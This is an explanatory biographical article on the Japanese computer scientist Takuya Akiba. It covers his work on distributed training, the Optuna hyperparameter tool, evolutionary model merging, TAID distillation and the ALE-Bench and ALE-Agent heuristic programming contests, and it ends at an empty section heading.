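# Takuya Akiba on Evolutionary Model Merging and Automated AI Research

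## Akiba's career and the search tools built before Sakana AI

Takuya Akiba (秋葉拓哉) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As of October 2026, he is Chief Scientist of Sakana AI, which David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded in Japan in 2023, and he heads the language model team in its RSI Lab. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the methods for building AI systems, including itself. Akiba also created Optuna, a free program that automatically tunes machine learning experiments.

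The team works on every stage of making a language model. In pre-training, engineers train a model from scratch on a large body of text. In post-training, they shape how it behaves, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. In a recruiting notice for the team, Sakana AI lists both stages along with evaluation, and describes the resulting models as one of the technical foundations of its RSI research. Pre-training is new for the company. At a symposium in Tokyo on October 26, 2026, Akiba announced a series of models, provisionally named Sawara, that the company will pre-train itself (Sakana AI, 2026).

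### Contests and graph algorithms

Akiba started programming in his first year of junior high school and soon took up competitive programming, in which contestants race to write code that solves algorithmic puzzles. In a University of Tokyo alumni interview, *Putting skills to the test in the midst of changing technology* (2024), he describes losing a contest for high school students to a gifted mathematician who knew less about computers. The winner's code was messy, but it ran faster than Akiba's clean code because it used a better algorithm. After that, Akiba began studying algorithms seriously.

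He placed ninth at Google Code Jam in 2010 and fourth at the TopCoder Open in 2012, won a bronze medal at the 2012 world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, and took first place in the ICFP programming contest in 2013. In April of that year his rating on TopCoder, then the busiest contest site, was the fourth highest in the world. (He came back to contests much later, as a coauthor of ALE-Bench, a 2025 test for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and try again.)

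Akiba finished his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2015, after two years, with research on algorithms for very large graphs, such as the connections on a social network. His papers from that period in the ML Anthology catalogue include one on finding shortest paths quickly in large networks and one on choosing the people through whom a message would spread furthest. Real networks are hard to describe mathematically, so researchers in this field often cannot prove that a method is the fastest or explain why it is fast, and they judge it by its measured running time. Akiba told the university that this suited him, and in much of his later work he was also willing to measure first and explain later.

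After about a year as an assistant professor at the National Institute of Informatics, Akiba changed fields. He said in the interview that the important problems in his area were gradually being solved and that deep learning had begun to produce results. In 2016 he joined Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, and learned deep learning from scratch, partly by reading other people's source code.

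### Training on a thousand GPUs

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by repeating a short cycle. The computer runs a small batch of examples (a minibatch) through the network, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error (the gradient), and moves the weights a small step that way. In 2017 it took about a week on one graphics processor (GPU) to train ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Akiba, Fukuda and Suzuki (2017) pointed out in *ChainerMN* that such waits leave a researcher few chances for trial and error. They built an add-on that let Chainer, the company's deep learning software, spread one training run over many GPUs.

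Each GPU in this scheme holds a full copy of the network and works on its own minibatch. The results can be combined asynchronously or synchronously. In asynchronous training, each GPU sends its gradient to a central server as soon as it is ready, collects the latest weights and continues without waiting for the others. A gradient may therefore arrive after other GPUs have changed the weights it was computed from. In synchronous training, all the GPUs finish their minibatches, average their gradients and make the same update together, which amounts to one step with a much larger minibatch. Many researchers at the time preferred asynchronous training. Akiba chose synchronous training, citing other researchers' experiments in which it converged faster and more stably, and the mature communication software already available for it from supercomputing. On 128 GPUs, the system ran about 101 times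 as fast as on one.

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, had meanwhile used synchronous training at Facebook to train ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 GPUs. Going faster was difficult because adding GPUs increases the minibatch (the number of images processed per step), and very large minibatches disrupt training, especially near the start. Facebook's rule was to raise the learning rate, which scales each weight update, in proportion to the minibatch. Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, used 1,024 GPUs with 32 images each, or 32,768 images per step, for which the rule gives a learning rate of 0.1 × 32,768 / 256 = 12.8.

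They tamed the start of training in two ways. First, they held the learning rate at half that value for the first 40 passes through the data. They also began with a different update method, RMSprop, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and then moved smoothly to ordinary SGD. Leaving out the learning rate that multiplies the whole step, their update was

Δₜ = μ₁Δₜ₋₁ − (α_SGD + α_RMSprop / (√mₜ + ε)) gₜ

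where gₜ is the current gradient, mₜ a running average of its square, μ₁ the share of the previous step that carries over, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. At the outset α_SGD is close to zero, so RMSprop dominates. By the end of the transition α_SGD is 1 and α_RMSprop is zero. A sudden switch had damaged the results in their early tests.

Ninety passes through ImageNet took an average of 897.9 seconds over five runs, just under 15 minutes. The final accuracy was 74.9 percent, which Akiba and his coauthors described as comparable with earlier results, though Facebook's slower run had reached 76.3 percent. The fastest earlier time in their comparison was 31 minutes, on 1,600 Intel processors. The run in *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (2019) soon beat the Akiba team's time, taking 74.7 seconds. Synchronous training, the method Akiba's team chose, is now far more common than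 asynchronous training.

### How Optuna searches

A recipe like that one has many hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the initial learning rate, the point at which SGD takes over and the length of the handover. Hyperparameter optimization automates the search for good values. At Preferred Networks, Akiba proposed a new tool for this, wrote the first version and built up the team. The company released it as open source in December 2018, and *Optuna* (Akiba, Sano and colleagues, 2019) describes its design.

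The user first writes an objective function, ordinary Python code that takes hyperparameters, trains a model with them and returns a score. In Optuna's documentation, one run of this function is a "trial" and the whole search is a "study".

Earlier tools such as Hyperopt required the user to define the search space, the full set of possible settings, before the search began. This gets awkward when one setting depends on another. A three-layer network needs three layer widths and a one-layer network needs only one, so the user has to nest each case inside the last. Optuna builds the search space while the code runs, a style its developers call "define-by-run". The code requests a number of layers, receives, say, two, and then runs an ordinary loop twice, requesting a width each time.

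The sampler chooses the requested values based on earlier scores. The default sampler, TPE, splits past trials into a better and a worse group and favours values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. It can treat each hyperparameter separately, while another sampler, CMA-ES, also takes into account how hyperparameters vary together. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that proposes many candidates, scores them and builds the next round from the best. Akiba used evolutionary algorithms again in the 2024 work on merging language models. CMA-ES is harder to use with define-by-run code, which doesn't specify in advance which hyperparameters will occur together. Optuna therefore samples them independently at first, infers the combinations from those trials and then switches to CMA-ES.

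Finally, pruning stops weak trials early. The objective function reports its score at intervals during training. At certain checkpoints, Optuna compares that score with the scores of all earlier trials at the same point and continues the trial only if it ranks in the top 1/η, where η is a number the user sets. While fewer than η trials have reached a checkpoint, only the best of them may continue.

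In this example with invented numbers, a user wants the best image classifier they can train in four epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The user sets η to 2 and has checkpoints after epochs 1, 2 and 4. The percentages are accuracy on images not used in training.

| Trial | Layer widths | Learning rate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 0.01 | 70% | 78% | 84% |
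| 2 | 32, 100, 16 | 0.5 | 22%, stopped | | |
| 3 | 90, 40 | 0.003 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 4 | 120, 60 | 0.002 | 72% | 80%, stopped | |

Trial 1 has no competition and runs to the end. Trial 2 is the worse of two at the first checkpoint, so Optuna stops it. Trial 3 leads at every checkpoint, so the sampler chooses similar settings for trial 4. Trial 4 comes second of four after one epoch, which puts it in the top half, and it continues. At the next checkpoint only three trials have scores, and half of three rounds down to one, so Optuna keeps only trial 3's place and stops trial 4. The study has used 11 epochs, where four full trials would have taken 16. Trial 4 might have finished ahead of trial 3, but the user will not find out because Optuna never resumes a stopped trial.

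Pruning can let a search try many more configurations in the same time. Akiba and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a small network that reads house numbers in photographs, giving each study four hours on one GPU and repeating it 40 times. TPE averaged 35.8 trials per study without pruning and 1,278.6 with it. Optuna stopped 1,271.5 of the latter early, so only about seven per study ran to completion, but the search still reduced the test error faster than it did without pruning.

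The samplers stood out less. TPE followed by CMA-ES did worse than random search on only one of 56 standard test problems, but GPyOpt, a rival tool with a more computationally demanding statistical model, found better solutions than this combination on 34. GPyOpt also took about twenty times as long to finish a study. The extra time hardly matters if each trial takes hours, and Akiba and colleagues suggested a sampler of GPyOpt's type for such cases.

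Optuna isn't limited to neural networks, because it needs only a function that takes settings and returns a number, however that number is computed. The team also tried it on RocksDB, a data storage program with more than a hundred adjustable parameters. By tuning 34 of them, Optuna cut the time for a fixed set of file operations from 372 seconds to 30. On the video encoder FFmpeg, it did no better than the developers' second-best preset.

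Preferred Networks and outside volunteers have continued to develop Optuna since Akiba left. In *PFN Releases Fast, Memory-Efficient Rust Implementation of Optuna*, Preferred Networks (2026) reported over 18.3 million downloads a month in September 2026, about six times the figure two years before, and mentioned growing use in materials science, including the prediction of crystal structures. Automated software tests download the same package repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many people use Optuna. The same is true of the total on pepy.tech's *optuna* page, more than 293 million downloads. Add-ons built by other researchers are a firmer sign of use. Ozaki, Watanabe and Yanase (2026), in *OptunaHub*, counted more than 100 add-on packages on a sharing site for Optuna, several of them from the inventors of the methods they implement.

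### Japanese language models at Stability AI

Akiba changed direction a second time after seven years in deep learning, when he was vice president for machine learning infrastructure at Preferred Networks. He told the University of Tokyo that he wanted to focus entirely on generative AI, although he had no experience with language models. In 2023 he became a senior research scientist in the Japanese operation of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

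That August the Japanese team released Japanese StableLM Alpha, a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), in a base version and a version that follows instructions. Akiba (2023) described the training in a September talk, *Stability AI Japanにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発* ("Research and development of large language models at Stability AI Japan"). The base model learned from 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half Japanese and half English. About 85 percent of the text came from the web. The team began training with passages of 64 tokens and lengthened them to 2,048 over 20,000 steps, because this had made training steadier and more efficient in trial runs with a smaller model. They also tried DoReMi, a Google method for choosing the mix of data automatically, but it did not work, so they weighted each kind of text by its quantity instead. For the instruction version,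 they fine-tuned the base model on three collections of example instructions and conversations, including a Japanese translation of one from Anthropic.

The team had found no easy way to measure how well a model handled Japanese, so they adapted an existing test suite with help from the community. They later added a Japanese version of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, automatically grades answers to 160 two-turn questions.

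Akiba spent the rest of the September talk on questions he could not answer, and invited advice. A model improves predictably if its size and its training text grow together, but Japanese text is limited, so the team had added English text. He asked whether it was better to train on both languages from the start or to take a finished English model and continue training it in Japanese. He also asked whether the second approach would work better with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. A Japanese tokenizer makes the model write faster, but makes it harder to carry over what the model learned in English.

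In a second talk in October, *LLMの開発は難しい?簡単?* ("Is developing LLMs hard? Easy?"), Akiba (2023) said that making an LLM is easy but making a better one is hard. He presented the easy part as a speed run: get GPUs, download a public dataset, install and run an existing training program, then do much the same for fine-tuning. This could produce a language model with almost no new code. He thought data probably mattered most in pre-training, but it was difficult to check which data had affected the model and how. He guessed that good, varied fine-tuning data might ultimately make the biggest difference, and that time spent refining the architecture might be better spent training a larger model for longer. He also noted that the credits of GPT-4's technical report listed more people under evaluation than under any other area, and suggested that more accurate evaluation might make improving models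 more efficient.

Akiba's doubts about scale were about the work it left for people like him. In the interview with the University of Tokyo, published in May 2024, he said generative AI was "guaranteed" to improve with more data, but that the algorithms merely extended earlier work and everyone was doing much the same thing. He wanted to write programs that not just anyone could write. By then he had moved to Sakana AI, which aimed to compete on ingenuity, and he and his colleagues had begun searching for new models by combining existing ones.

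## New models made from existing ones: evolutionary merging and TAID

Model merging combines the weights or layers of existing models into a new one, without gradient training. Fine-tuning also starts from an existing model, but trains it further. Pooling the answers of several models also avoids training, but every model has to process every question, while merging the weights of three models gives a single model no bigger than each of them. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher".

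By early 2024, merging was popular with hobbyists, who used a free toolkit called mergekit and chose their recipes largely by intuition. Sakana AI (2024) reported that its researchers had tried to merge Japanese and mathematical models by hand and found no good recipe. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the recipes instead. Akiba started the project, wrote its design document and began the experiments on mixing weights, while Yujin Tang led the work on recombining layers.

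### Averaging the weights of two models

At the NLP Colloquium, a Japanese seminar series, Akiba (2024) gave a talk in April with the same title as the paper. The simplest recipe on the slides is

θ_new = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the weights of models A and B, and α is A's share of the mix. If a particular weight is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and α is 0.75, the new weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The computer does the same for all the other weights, several billion of them. Both models need the same architecture, so that each weight in A has a counterpart in B.

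Akiba's slides add that averaging weights basically fails unless both models were fine-tuned from the same base. This is because a weight's position in a network has no fixed meaning. Suppose two tiny networks, A and B, both take inputs x and y and compute 3x + y. In A, the first hidden unit passes on x and the second passes on y, and the output is three times the first plus the second. B has the same two units and output weights in the opposite order. Averaging A and B gives two identical units that each output (x + y)/2, with output weights of 2, so the merged network computes 2x + 2y. Models fine-tuned from the same base inherit the same arrangement of units and usually stay close to it.

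Even then, fine-tuning can change the same weight in opposite directions in different models. If the weight above was 0.5 in the base model, then A raised it by 0.3, B lowered it by 0.3, and an even average would cancel both changes. Akiba and colleagues combined two published remedies, DARE and TIES, which work on each model's changes from the base. DARE drops a random share of each model's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

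### What the algorithm searches

Parameter-space merging mixes the weights of models with the same architecture. The search could tune every layer separately, which would take about 200 numbers for three 32-layer models, but Akiba and colleagues found that this brought no notable improvement, which they attributed to the small amount of data. They settled on two numbers per source model, its weight in the mix and its density, which is the share of its changes that the merge keeps. With three source models, the search therefore covers six continuous values.

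The team ran this search in Optuna, using its CMA-ES sampler with default settings. In each round, CMA-ES generated nine recipes. The program built the nine merged models, tested each one on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, and scored it by the share of correct answers. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. After 1,000 trials, the team kept the recipe with the highest score.

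Data-flow-space merging keeps the models' weights unchanged and searches for a path through their layers. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, each step could use any of 64 layers or none, which gives 65⁶⁰ paths, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸. Early trials showed that repeating or reordering layers could harm performance, so the team fixed the order: all of the first model's layers, then all of the second's, with the whole sequence repeated to make three copies. The search only switches each of these 192 slots on or off, which still leaves 2¹⁹² paths, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

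A layer can produce odd results when its input comes from a layer it did not train with, so the search also tunes a multiplier for each such jump. In one finished model, removing the multipliers lowered performance by more than 20 percent. The team again used CMA-ES, this time in the EvoJAX library, with 128 candidates in each of 100 rounds. The two methods also work in sequence, with the model produced by merging weights used as one of the models in a data-flow search.

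### EvoLLM-JP

In the main experiment, Akiba and colleagues searched for a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. They merged Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of English primary school maths questions. For the search, the researchers translated 1,069 questions from its test portion, because open maths models had already been trained on the training portion. For the final test, they used the other 250 test questions, which are available in Japanese in MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K.

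The table gives two scores on MGSM. The first comes from the team's own test, in which models saw no worked examples and had to reason in Japanese. The second comes from the Japanese test suite that Akiba's former team at Stability AI had adapted. That suite uses different prompts and includes worked examples. The last column is the suite's average over nine tasks, including MGSM.

| Model | Parameters | Maths, own test | Maths, test suite | Suite average |
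| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shisa Gamma | 7B | 9.6 | 29.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7B | 18.4 | 38.8 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7B | 30.0 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| Weight merge of all three | 7B | 52.0 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| Data-flow merge of Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10B | 36.4 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Weight merge, then data-flow merge with Shisa Gamma | 10B | 55.2 | 40.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 18.0 | 30.4 | 64.5 |
| Japanese StableLM | 70B | 17.2 | 37.2 | 68.3 |
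| Swallow | 70B | 13.6 | 45.2 | 71.5 |

On the team's own test, GPT-3.5 scored 50.4 and GPT-4 78.8.

The weight merge is the convincing result. It beat all three sources on both maths tests, and much of the gain came from the search, since DARE and TIES with standard settings reached only 35.2. Fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2 at best and lowered the fine-tuned model's general Japanese score. The combined merge is harder to recommend. Its lead of 3.2 points on the team's own test is eight questions out of 250, and it scored ten points lower than the weight merge on the test suite, despite being larger. The team also tried every ordering of the source models in the data-flow experiments and reported the best scores, which slightly inflates those results.

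The comparison with 70B models depends heavily on the test. Swallow's score rises from 13.6 to 45.2 with the suite's prompts, leaving it five points behind the weight merge and ahead of the combined one. WizardMath scores 83.2 on GSM8K in English. Most of the mathematical ability was therefore already in the source models, and merging made it usable in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues observed this in a 13B data-flow merge, which solved some problems that its maths source had reasoned through correctly but answered in English.

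The method also depends on good source models. Weight merging two 13B models scored only 31.2 on the team's own test, because they were weaker at maths than the 7B source models. Adding eight irrelevant models, including a German one and a biomedical one, did less damage than one might expect, lowering the score from 50.0 to 40.8.

Overfitting to the benchmark is a subtler risk. The search and test questions do not overlap, and six numbers leave little room to memorise answers, but both sets come from the same collection, so the search favours recipes that suit that collection's style of question. The weight merge did beat Shisa Gamma by 4.4 points on the suite average, but about half of that gain came from the maths task. Reading comprehension improved a lot, while the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 72.1 to 65.7.

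A merged model inherits its source models' licence restrictions as well as their abilities. WizardMath's licence allows only non-commercial research, so Sakana AI released EvoLLM-JP under the same restriction. The team then replaced WizardMath with a model under an open licence and got almost the same maths score, 52.4.

Akiba and colleagues also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA, an English model that answers questions about images. On 50 questions about pictures of Japanese life, the weight merge scored 51.2 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 41.1 for LLaVA and 40.5 for an earlier Japanese model.

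### Later work on merging

A search guided by a single score tends to discard models that are excellent at one task but poor at another, even though they might be useful parents. Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) kept such models in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*. Akiba, a coauthor, started the project with Tang, who proposed the algorithm. Akiba wrote the code that spread the search over many machines.

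CycleQD starts from three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one each for coding, database queries and operating system tasks. It keeps a grid of models for each skill. In the coding grid, a model's database and operating system scores determine its cell, and each cell holds only the best coding model found so far. In each round, the algorithm merges two models from one grid, alters the result slightly and tries to place it in all three grids. The next round merges models from another skill's grid. Finally, the algorithm merges the best model from each grid into one.

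The final model averaged 52.4 percent on the three skills, compared with 47.0 for a model fine-tuned on all the data together and 53.7 for GPT-3.5. Averaging the three experts' changes equally, with no search, gave 46.7. Tuning the shares with CMA-ES gave 46.9, so the search that had been so valuable for EvoLLM-JP added almost nothing here. NSGA-II, an established evolutionary algorithm that handles several goals at once, reached 51.6, so most of CycleQD's advantage over CMA-ES did not require its new grid system. Compatibility still limited merging. When Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of image models, merges of more similar models tended to retain more of the original models' skill.

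*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), a Sakana AI paper that did not involve Akiba, removed another manual choice. Earlier methods fixed in advance which groups of weights shared a mixing ratio. The paper's algorithm, M2N2, picks a random split point for each merge and uses one ratio before it and the reverse ratio after it. Repeated merges produce more complicated divisions. Models also compete for credit on each training example. If ten models solve an example, each gets a tenth of the credit, and a model that solves it alone gets all of it. For the second parent, the algorithm favours a model that succeeds where the first fails.

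M2N2 could also start from random networks. In one hour of computing, it evolved a small classifier of handwritten digits about as accurate as one that took CMA-ES 15 hours. The algorithm also added random noise to the weights, so merging alone did not produce this result. The researchers left the noise out when they merged ready-made models, since random changes do not work well on large models.

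Merging remains an active field in 2026. Both mergekit and Optuna's sharing site offer the evolutionary method, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) covers it alongside a newer library, Mergenetic. According to the survey, Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one, produces merges of competitive quality with far fewer trials, especially when only the mixing ratios vary. The six-number search behind EvoLLM-JP was close to that case. Akiba's own team has gone back to pre-training.

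### TAID and TinySwallow

Merging produces models about as large as their sources, or larger. To get a capable model small enough for a phone, Akiba's colleagues turned to distillation. *TAID* (Shing, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a new distillation method. Makoto Shing devised the method and ran the experiments. Akiba started the project with Shing and was its main adviser.

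In ordinary training, a model learns only which word came next in the text. A student model that learns from a teacher model's probabilities also learns which other words would have been reasonable. In an example from Sakana AI, the teacher continues the sentence "Sakana AI develops efficient methods for …" by giving "AI" a probability of 35 percent, "ML" 25 percent and "LLM" 15 percent.

A much larger teacher can produce a worse student, even if it is a better model, because the student has too few parameters to reproduce all the teacher's fine distinctions. When trained with the standard measure of error, the KL divergence, the student tends to spread probability too evenly over the options. Reversing the measure makes the student concentrate on a few likely words and neglect the rare ones.

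TAID (temporally adaptive interpolated distillation) gives the student an easier target that gradually becomes the teacher:

p_t = softmax((1 − t) · student logits + t · teacher logits)

Logits are a model's raw scores for each possible next word, and softmax turns them into probabilities. At t = 0 the target is the student's own output, and at t = 1 it is the teacher's. Suppose there are two possible words, and the student gives them logits of 0 and 0 while the teacher gives them 2 and 0. The first word's probability is then 50 percent for the student, 88 percent for the teacher, and 73 percent for the target at t = 0.5. The program recalculates the target as the student improves, but treats it as fixed within each update so that the student moves towards the target and not the reverse.

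The pace depends on how quickly the student is learning. At step n, the program measures the relative fall in the error J since the previous step, where J is the KL divergence between the target and the student:

δₙ = (Jₙ₋₁ − Jₙ) / (Jₙ₋₁ + ε)

Again, ε only prevents division by zero. A running average of these values, mₙ, then sets the next step:

tₙ = tₙ₋₁ + α · sigmoid(mₙ) · (1 − tₙ₋₁)

Here α is a fixed step size, and the sigmoid function maps mₙ to a value between 0 and 1. t rises faster when the error falls quickly, and the last factor shortens the steps as t approaches 1. A linear schedule sets a minimum for t, so t keeps rising even if the student stops improving.

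Shing and colleagues tested the idea on a student with 70 million parameters and teachers with 410 million to 6.9 billion. With TAID, the student improved steadily as the teachers got larger, but it didn't with either version of the KL divergence. In a separate conversation test, a student with 1.1 billion parameters, taught by Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, scored 4.05 on MT-Bench with TAID and 2.71 with the standard method. Raising t at a constant rate gave 3.44, so the adaptive pace helped. The benefit was much smaller in continued pre-training, where TAID averaged 40.10 over six tests and the standard method averaged 39.91.

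Sakana AI developed TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model, with the Swallow team at the Institute of Science Tokyo. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about a twentieth of the size. According to Sakana AI's *TinySwallow-1.5B* model card, the model was also further pre-trained on Japanese text, so its performance can't be credited to TAID alone. Sakana AI showed it running on an iPhone 14 and called it the best Japanese model of its size. It based that claim on a chart of average benchmark scores and gave no figures in the text.

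Sakana AI's English sister model, *TAID-LLM-1.5B*, used a 72B teacher and a 1.5B student from the previous Qwen generation. Shing and colleagues reported that it averaged 52.27 on a benchmark suite for small models, compared with 51.31 for the closest competitor, SmolLM-1.7B, and 46.19 for Qwen2-1.5B.

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, gives TinySwallow-1.5B a score of 0.01 and two Gemini 3 models 9.99. However, it lists the name of TinySwallow's base version, and Sakana AI directs people who want a model that follows instructions to a separate version, so the low score may be due mostly to testing the wrong one. By June 2025 the Institute of Science Tokyo, in *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025), was recommending either of two newer models, Qwen3-1.7B or its own 2B model, to people who needed a very small pre-trained model for Japanese. TinySwallow's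 instruction version has since been merged with three related models, using Sakana AI's evolutionary method, to make *TinyQwens-Merge-1.5B*.

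## AI agents in programming and data science contests

The search behind EvoLLM-JP could try 1,000 recipes because a program scored each one. An agent can look for better code in the same way, by writing a program, running it, reading the score and trying to improve on it. This is one form of inference-time scaling, which means getting better answers by using more computation when running a model rather than when training it. Akiba's team tested the approach mainly in contests, which provide a scoring system and human results for comparison.

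### Problems with no known best answer

In most programming contests, every problem has a right answer and a judging program marks each submission correct or incorrect. By 2025, leading language models rivalled strong human contestants in these contests. In a heuristic contest, nobody knows the best possible answer, so contestants compete for the highest score and can keep improving their programs until time runs out.

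AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds 10 to 18 of these AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHC) a year, each with around 1,000 entrants. Some last about four hours and others one or two weeks. In AHC006, for example, contestants had to write a program that picks 50 out of 1,000 delivery orders and plans a short route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off point. Imajuku (2025), in *W&B Meetup #24 in Tokyo*, a talk by a colleague of Akiba's, counted the possible answers:

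C(1000, 50) × 100! / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 7.84 × 10²²⁷

The first factor is the number of ways to pick the orders, and 100! is the number of ways to arrange their 100 stops. Each of the 50 pickups has to come before its drop-off, and each of these requirements halves the number of arrangements. The program has two seconds per test case, so it cannot check every possible answer. A common alternative is simulated annealing, which starts with any valid answer and makes random changes. It keeps changes that improve the answer. To avoid getting stuck too early, it also sometimes accepts a change that makes the answer worse, but it does this less often as time passes.

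Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) worked with AtCoder's help to turn 40 past AHC problems into *ALE-Bench*, a test for AI systems. Akiba started and managed the project and helped design the benchmark. The team presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

An agent taking the test can read the problem, generate test inputs, run its code in a copy of AtCoder's system and look at pictures of what the code does. It can repeat these steps until time runs out, but it submits a final program only once, and the software scores that program on hidden inputs. According to Imajuku, agents may use other tools but may not search the web for anything related to the contests.

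The software then calculates where the program would have ranked among the original human entrants. It converts that rank into a "performance" value, similar to a chess Elo rating and usually between 0 and 3500. The average for human contestants is 1260. AtCoder also gives each person an overall rating, a weighted average of performances that favours high results and frequent entry. This works well for people, because one bad day barely lowers their rating, but it overstates the ability of an AI system that does very well on some problems and badly on others.

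In the first results, OpenAI's o3 did best when models could not revise their answers, with an average performance of 1044. When models could revise their code for four hours, o4-mini averaged 1520 and earned a rating of 2104. That rating would put it in the top 11.8 percent of human contestants, but its average puts it only in the top 22.3 percent. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5 percent of problems, while people with similar ratings did so 56.2 percent of the time. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance rather than rating.

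They also checked whether the models had memorised old solutions. Performance did not change noticeably on contests held after a model's training data ended, and an AHC organiser who read the 12 best programs found no sign of copying. In August 2025, Imajuku reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 and o4-mini, and that the same model did better when it used more tokens to think.

### How ALE-Agent works

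Kohki Horie built ALE-Agent for these contests, initially using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompts contain expert advice on standard techniques such as simulated annealing, including how to choose the random changes and how to make the code faster. The agent runs a best-first search, in which it picks the most promising program so far and prompts the model to improve it. It requests several different improvements at once, so that one unlucky revision does not make it abandon a good approach.

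Imajuku and colleagues added these two features one at a time and tested each version on ten problems.

| Version | Short contests | Long contests | Average | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 1121 | 1213 | 1167 | $7.64 |
| With expert advice | 1448 | 1079 | 1264 | $11.12 |
| With advice and wider search | 2285 | 1474 | 1879 | $100.33 |

The full version's average would put it in the top 6.8 percent of contestants. Most of the improvement came from the wider search, but it also cost nine times as much, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better search method rather than more searching. A specialised agent seems to help, since OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, averaged only 903 on the same problems with the same model. Its low costs suggest that it often stopped early.

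The agent is much weaker in long contests than in short ones. It writes about 1,000 programs in four hours, which no person could do, and in a short contest that can make up for weaker ideas. In a two-week contest, people have time to experiment and find a more sophisticated approach. However, the agent had only four hours even on the long problems, which may explain some of the gap.

### From 154th place to first

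Old problems can only simulate a contest, so Sakana AI also entered ALE-Agent in live ones, with AtCoder's permission and under the account name "fishylene". Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that in its first two contests the agent placed 154th in AHC046 and then, on May 18, 2025, 21st in AHC047, out of more than 1,000 entrants. In AHC047, the agent approximated part of the score with a standard statistical formula, which let it evaluate more candidate answers in the same time. It also replaced simple random changes with a more varied set and rose from 82nd place to 21st.

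The agent also sometimes failed to fix its own bugs, misjudged how long its code would take to run, or kept polishing parts that hardly affected the score. After these entries, AtCoder worked with Sakana AI on new rules for using AI in its contests.

In *KaggleはAIに解けるか?* ("Can AI solve Kaggle?"), a talk to data science competitors on August 23, Akiba (2025) said that ALE-Agent was provisionally third in AHC052, which was still running. An OpenAI agent had already come second in AtCoder's world championship.

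ALE-Agent won its first contest, AHC058, on December 14, 2025, ahead of 804 human entrants. Contestants had to plan production and decide what to upgrade and when, using machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Sakana AI reported that the agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place. It briefly lost the lead to the contestant yosupo, who finished second, and regained it two and a half hours in.

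The problem's author expected contestants to compare many rough plans first and then refine the best ones with simulated annealing. A bad overall plan is hard to repair with small changes because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a 500-step plan invests in the wrong kind of machine from the beginning, changing one step will probably make it worse. ALE-Agent let simulated annealing rebuild large parts of the plan at once, using a greedy method, which always takes the step that looks best at the time. It assigned a "virtual power" to machines that were not yet running, so that the greedy method would assign some value to buying them early.

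Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected language models to struggle with it because a good greedy method seemed to need insight from experiments. Nochide was "stunned" by the result and called the agent's annealing method clever and unexpected, but noted that people had still done better on the greedy part and that the agent's logs did not contain that insight. The agent had won instead by trying a vast number of promising variations. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder and is a coauthor of ALE-Bench, said that the agent had previously done well by implementing expected solutions efficiently, and that this was the first time it had gone beyond them.

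By then the agent used two models, making 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. The entry cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees. The new version also summarised what it had learned from each batch of programs and used those notes to write the next batch. Sakana AI thinks this was important, but has not measured how much each component contributed.

ALE-Agent's rating after AHC058 was 2592, equivalent to 66th among active contestants, so the win does not make it the best heuristic programmer. The rating is also biased towards occasional brilliant results, a problem Imajuku and colleagues had warned about.

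### A fresh attempt or another revision

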